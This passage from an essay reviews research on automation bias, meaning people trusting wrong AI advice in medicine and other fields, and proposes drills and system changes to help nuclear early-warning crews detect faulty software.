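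Those who had experienced the misses later relied less on the alarms and made fewer errors of omission. But they were just as likely as the others to act on a wrong diagnosis. They seem to have learned only about the kind of failure they had met. If that holds for warning crews, practice with missed launches would not prepare them for false alarms, and they would need practice with both.

A longer course did not fully protect doctors from AI errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers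 deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but not enough. The 14-point difference between the groups also combines two effects. The flawed advice may have misled the physicians who received it, and they also did not receive three correct answers that the other group did.

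Professional experience partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

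*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did their usual work. Many of the studies that found a strong bias used paid online participants who had little reason to take care, so laboratory figures may therefore not apply to NORAD. But the radiologists were experts at a familiar task, and nobody has years of experience in recognising real nuclear attacks.

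### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Another common proposal is to make people commit to a judgment before the software shows its own. Four experiments compared this with showing the machine's answer first:

- Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 members of the public judge the guilt of three defendants, with wrong AI advice on the last.
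- Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays of 40 dogs.
- Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds while the AI got steadily worse.
- Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 that was usually right.

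| Experiment | Condition | Accuracy or score, machine first | Accuracy or score, person first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agudo and colleagues | AI wrong | 34% | 43% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | AI wrong, on findings experts usually agree about | 62% | 66% |
| Schlicker and colleagues | AI always wrong, in the last ten sounds | 65% | 52% |
| Everett and colleagues | AI usually right | 85% | 82% |

The figures are for decisions people made with the AI's answer available, and they show no consistent advantage for judging before seeing it. The differences in the trials by Agudo and Everett could easily be due to chance. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, the physicians who judged first did worse on their final decisions.

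In Agudo and colleagues' experiment, 66 per cent of the people who judged the last defendant before seeing the advice were right. After they saw the advice, which was wrong, only 43 per cent were right. An officer's first judgment may therefore be more useful as a separate record, sent up the chain of command unchanged, than as a way to improve the officer's final answer.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer also has drawbacks. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists who did this changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional judgments after seeing the AI's answers. When they had found something serious that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. A warning officer who has committed to an answer might be similarly reluctant to telephone a radar site.

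The order in which the person and the AI give their judgments can also affect the AI's output. When clinicians in the study by Everett and colleagues entered their own three diagnoses first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three in 48 per cent of the cases sampled, against 3 per cent when the AI went first. If a crew typed its suspicion into a language model, a matching answer would therefore be weak evidence. The crew should not enter its first judgment until the software has produced its own.

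### Accuracy figures and explanations

Schlicker and colleagues told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation tests, but during the experiment its accuracy fell from 90 per cent to zero over 40 heart sounds. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that they had noticed a decline. Those who judged first stayed about as accurate in their unaided judgments, but they lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. An accuracy figure from last year's tests could have the same effect on a warning crew whose software has just gone wrong.

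Feedback on the particular case looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations were wrong. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both, it is unclear whether the light or the general figure made the difference. A light like this would stay green if all the models made the same mistake, which is the failure that matters most in nuclear warning.

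An AI's explanations can help or mislead. In one experiment, cited in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five other experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. By that standard, "the radar at this site has detected nothing" is a useful explanation because a crew can telephone the site and check. A paragraph about how closely a heat signature resembles those of earlier missiles is much less useful because the crew would have to take it on trust.

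Little is known about how long any of these effects last. The clinicians in Everett and colleagues' study worked for an hour, and the physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' study worked through 40 heart sounds. Neither study tested them again later. A nuclear command would need to repeat its training and measure how quickly the benefit fades.

### An illustrative drill for a warning centre

The drill below is an illustration with invented details. It gives a crew two displays that agree because they share faulty software.

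At the start, the satellite display shows five missiles rising from a Russian missile field, with 97 per cent confidence. Six minutes later, when real missiles would have climbed into radar view, the radar display shows five tracks in matching positions, also with 97 per cent confidence. The crew do not know that one program now feeds both displays. After a recent update, it draws radar tracks where the satellite data predict them, even if the radar has detected nothing.

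The trainees should ask:

- Which readings reached us without passing through the same program?
- Should the radar be able to see these missiles by now?
- Has anyone changed the software recently?
- What could we check in the next minute that would change our minds?

The quickest check is to telephone the radar site and ask what its operators see on their own equipment, as long as their equipment does not run the same software. In this version the operators see nothing, and the crew then report: "Satellite warning of five missiles. Radar display agrees but shares software. Radar operators see nothing but should see missiles by now. Warning contradicted."

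The next officer passes on the last sentence word for word, so that the doubt is not lost between the warning centre and the conference call. Reporting doubt must also be as easy as reporting agreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. If officers can confirm a warning by pressing one button but must fill in a written form to question it, the form will discourage them from reporting doubt.

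A crew that trained only on this version would soon learn to reject every warning. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures affect people more strongly than its successes do, so a few faults might be enough to teach that habit. Instructors should therefore use several versions that begin with identical displays.

| Version | What the radar site sees on its own equipment | Best report |
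|---|---|---|
| Software fault, no missiles | Nothing, with the radar working | Contradicted |
| Real missiles, software working | Five tracks | Confirmed |
| Real missiles and the same software fault | Five tracks | Confirmed, with a faulty display |
| Line to the radar site down | Unknown | Not confirmed |

The third version is included because finding a fault does not rule out an attack. A crew that finds the bad update and stops looking would get it wrong.

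*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that a test's score must reflect both whether people catch the AI's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone. Instructors could calculate how often a crew was right when the best report was "contradicted", when it was "confirmed" and when it was "not confirmed", then average the three percentages. A crew that always rejected the warning would score 33 per cent, as would one that always confirmed it. Instructors should also set a minimum for each kind of report, because a crew could have a good average and still be dangerously poor at one of them.

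Trainers could also have each trainee write down a judgment from the separate readings before the shared displays appear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes measuring automation bias by counting how often people abandon a correct first judgment for a machine's wrong answer. Counting changes from wrong to right would show whether the crew also accepts good advice.

Real attacks would appear in half or more of the runs, whereas most alarms in real life are false, so instructors should tell crews that the mix is artificial. They should score crews on whether they describe the evidence correctly, not on how likely they think an attack is. Afterward, the crew should review the drill with an instructor. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, recommend such debriefings for medical students, who did not seem able to tell when AI had helped them and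 when it had harmed them.

### What training cannot fix

Time is the most obvious limit. Asking people to judge before seeing the AI's advice did not slow the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study. In Everett and colleagues' trial, it added about a minute and a half to cases that took over ten minutes, excluding clinicians who had not followed the instructions. A doctor can easily spare that, but a president with less than ten minutes to decide would lose at least 15 per cent of the time available. It is also unclear how well people keep to trained habits when rushed. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias.

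A long quiet period may weaken a crew's monitoring more than a short crisis does. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of aviation research, reports that people cannot watch effectively for rare signals over many hours. Surprise drills during ordinary shifts would give crews some failures to find. The drills would have to run on equipment that cannot send anything to the live system, because a training tape caused a false attack warning in 1979.

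Crews may also lose the ability to work without the software. *The digital scalpel*, a commentary on surgery, draws a parallel with pilots whose manual skills declined as they came to rely on autopilots, and recommends that training preserve basic operating skills. Warning crews could regularly assess satellite and radar readings with the AI switched off. This becomes harder as the number of sensors grows, and at some point no crew could do the whole job by hand, though they might still check a few of the most important readings.

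Obedience and career pressure are harder to overcome through training. An officer may know why two displays are not independent and still say nothing when a general demands a yes or no. Hill and Gerras note that overloaded staff can ask for help, give up or improvise, but that giving up is "deeply counter-cultural in the military". Senior officers should therefore take part in the drill and practise accepting "not confirmed" as an answer. Given what happened at Malmstrom, commanders should also keep the scores out of promotion decisions.

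Presidents are the hardest to train. Few are known to have taken part in a realistic nuclear exercise, and nobody can suspend a president from duty for failing one. It would be more practical for the script of the conference call to require an officer to state which evidence does not depend on the same software, so that the president hears this without having to know to ask.

Even a well-trained crew in the drill would have no evidence to check if the screen showed only a combined score and they could not contact the radar site separately. But access to the evidence is not always enough. The physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' study could replay every heart sound as often as they liked, and most still did not notice that the AI was failing.

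### Whether to change the system or the training first

The research gives considerable support to changing the system first. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier experiments, concludes that automation bias affects experts and teams as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Schlicker and colleagues want software to signal its own uncertainty and organisations to monitor it for faults, instead of leaving that to busy doctors. Qazi and colleagues' traffic light improved the scores of physicians who had already received training.

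Changing the alert posture would go further. If a government gave up the option of launching before enemy warheads landed, somebody else would have time to find the mistake when a crew wrongly confirmed an attack. Hill and Gerras have the same doubts about human performance, but they conclude that armed forces will probably end up letting machines make lethal decisions to keep up with the pace of war. That argument is weak for nuclear launch, because a government with submarines at sea does not have to match the speed of the machines.

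Kahn and colleagues, on the other hand, call automation bias "primarily a human factors and training issue". Crews can begin training on the equipment they already have, whereas a new warning display may take years to buy and certify, and a change in launch policy needs a president who supports it. The review's conclusion is also compatible with this view, because training that cannot prevent a bias may still reduce it, as Bahner and colleagues found for missed alarms. The speed of training is a good reason to start now, but not to rely on it, because an academy can add a course within a year and a government could then cite that course as proof of human control while leaving the displays unchanged.

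Crews that lack access to separate sensor readings should be given it before any training, because training cannot replace it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that the safeguards which best reduce over-reliance are often the ones users find most frustrating. Officers may therefore press for their removal unless training has shown them what the safeguards catch. Drills can also show the people who buy the equipment what to change. If several competent crews cannot work out in time that two displays share a program, the displays should indicate that they do.
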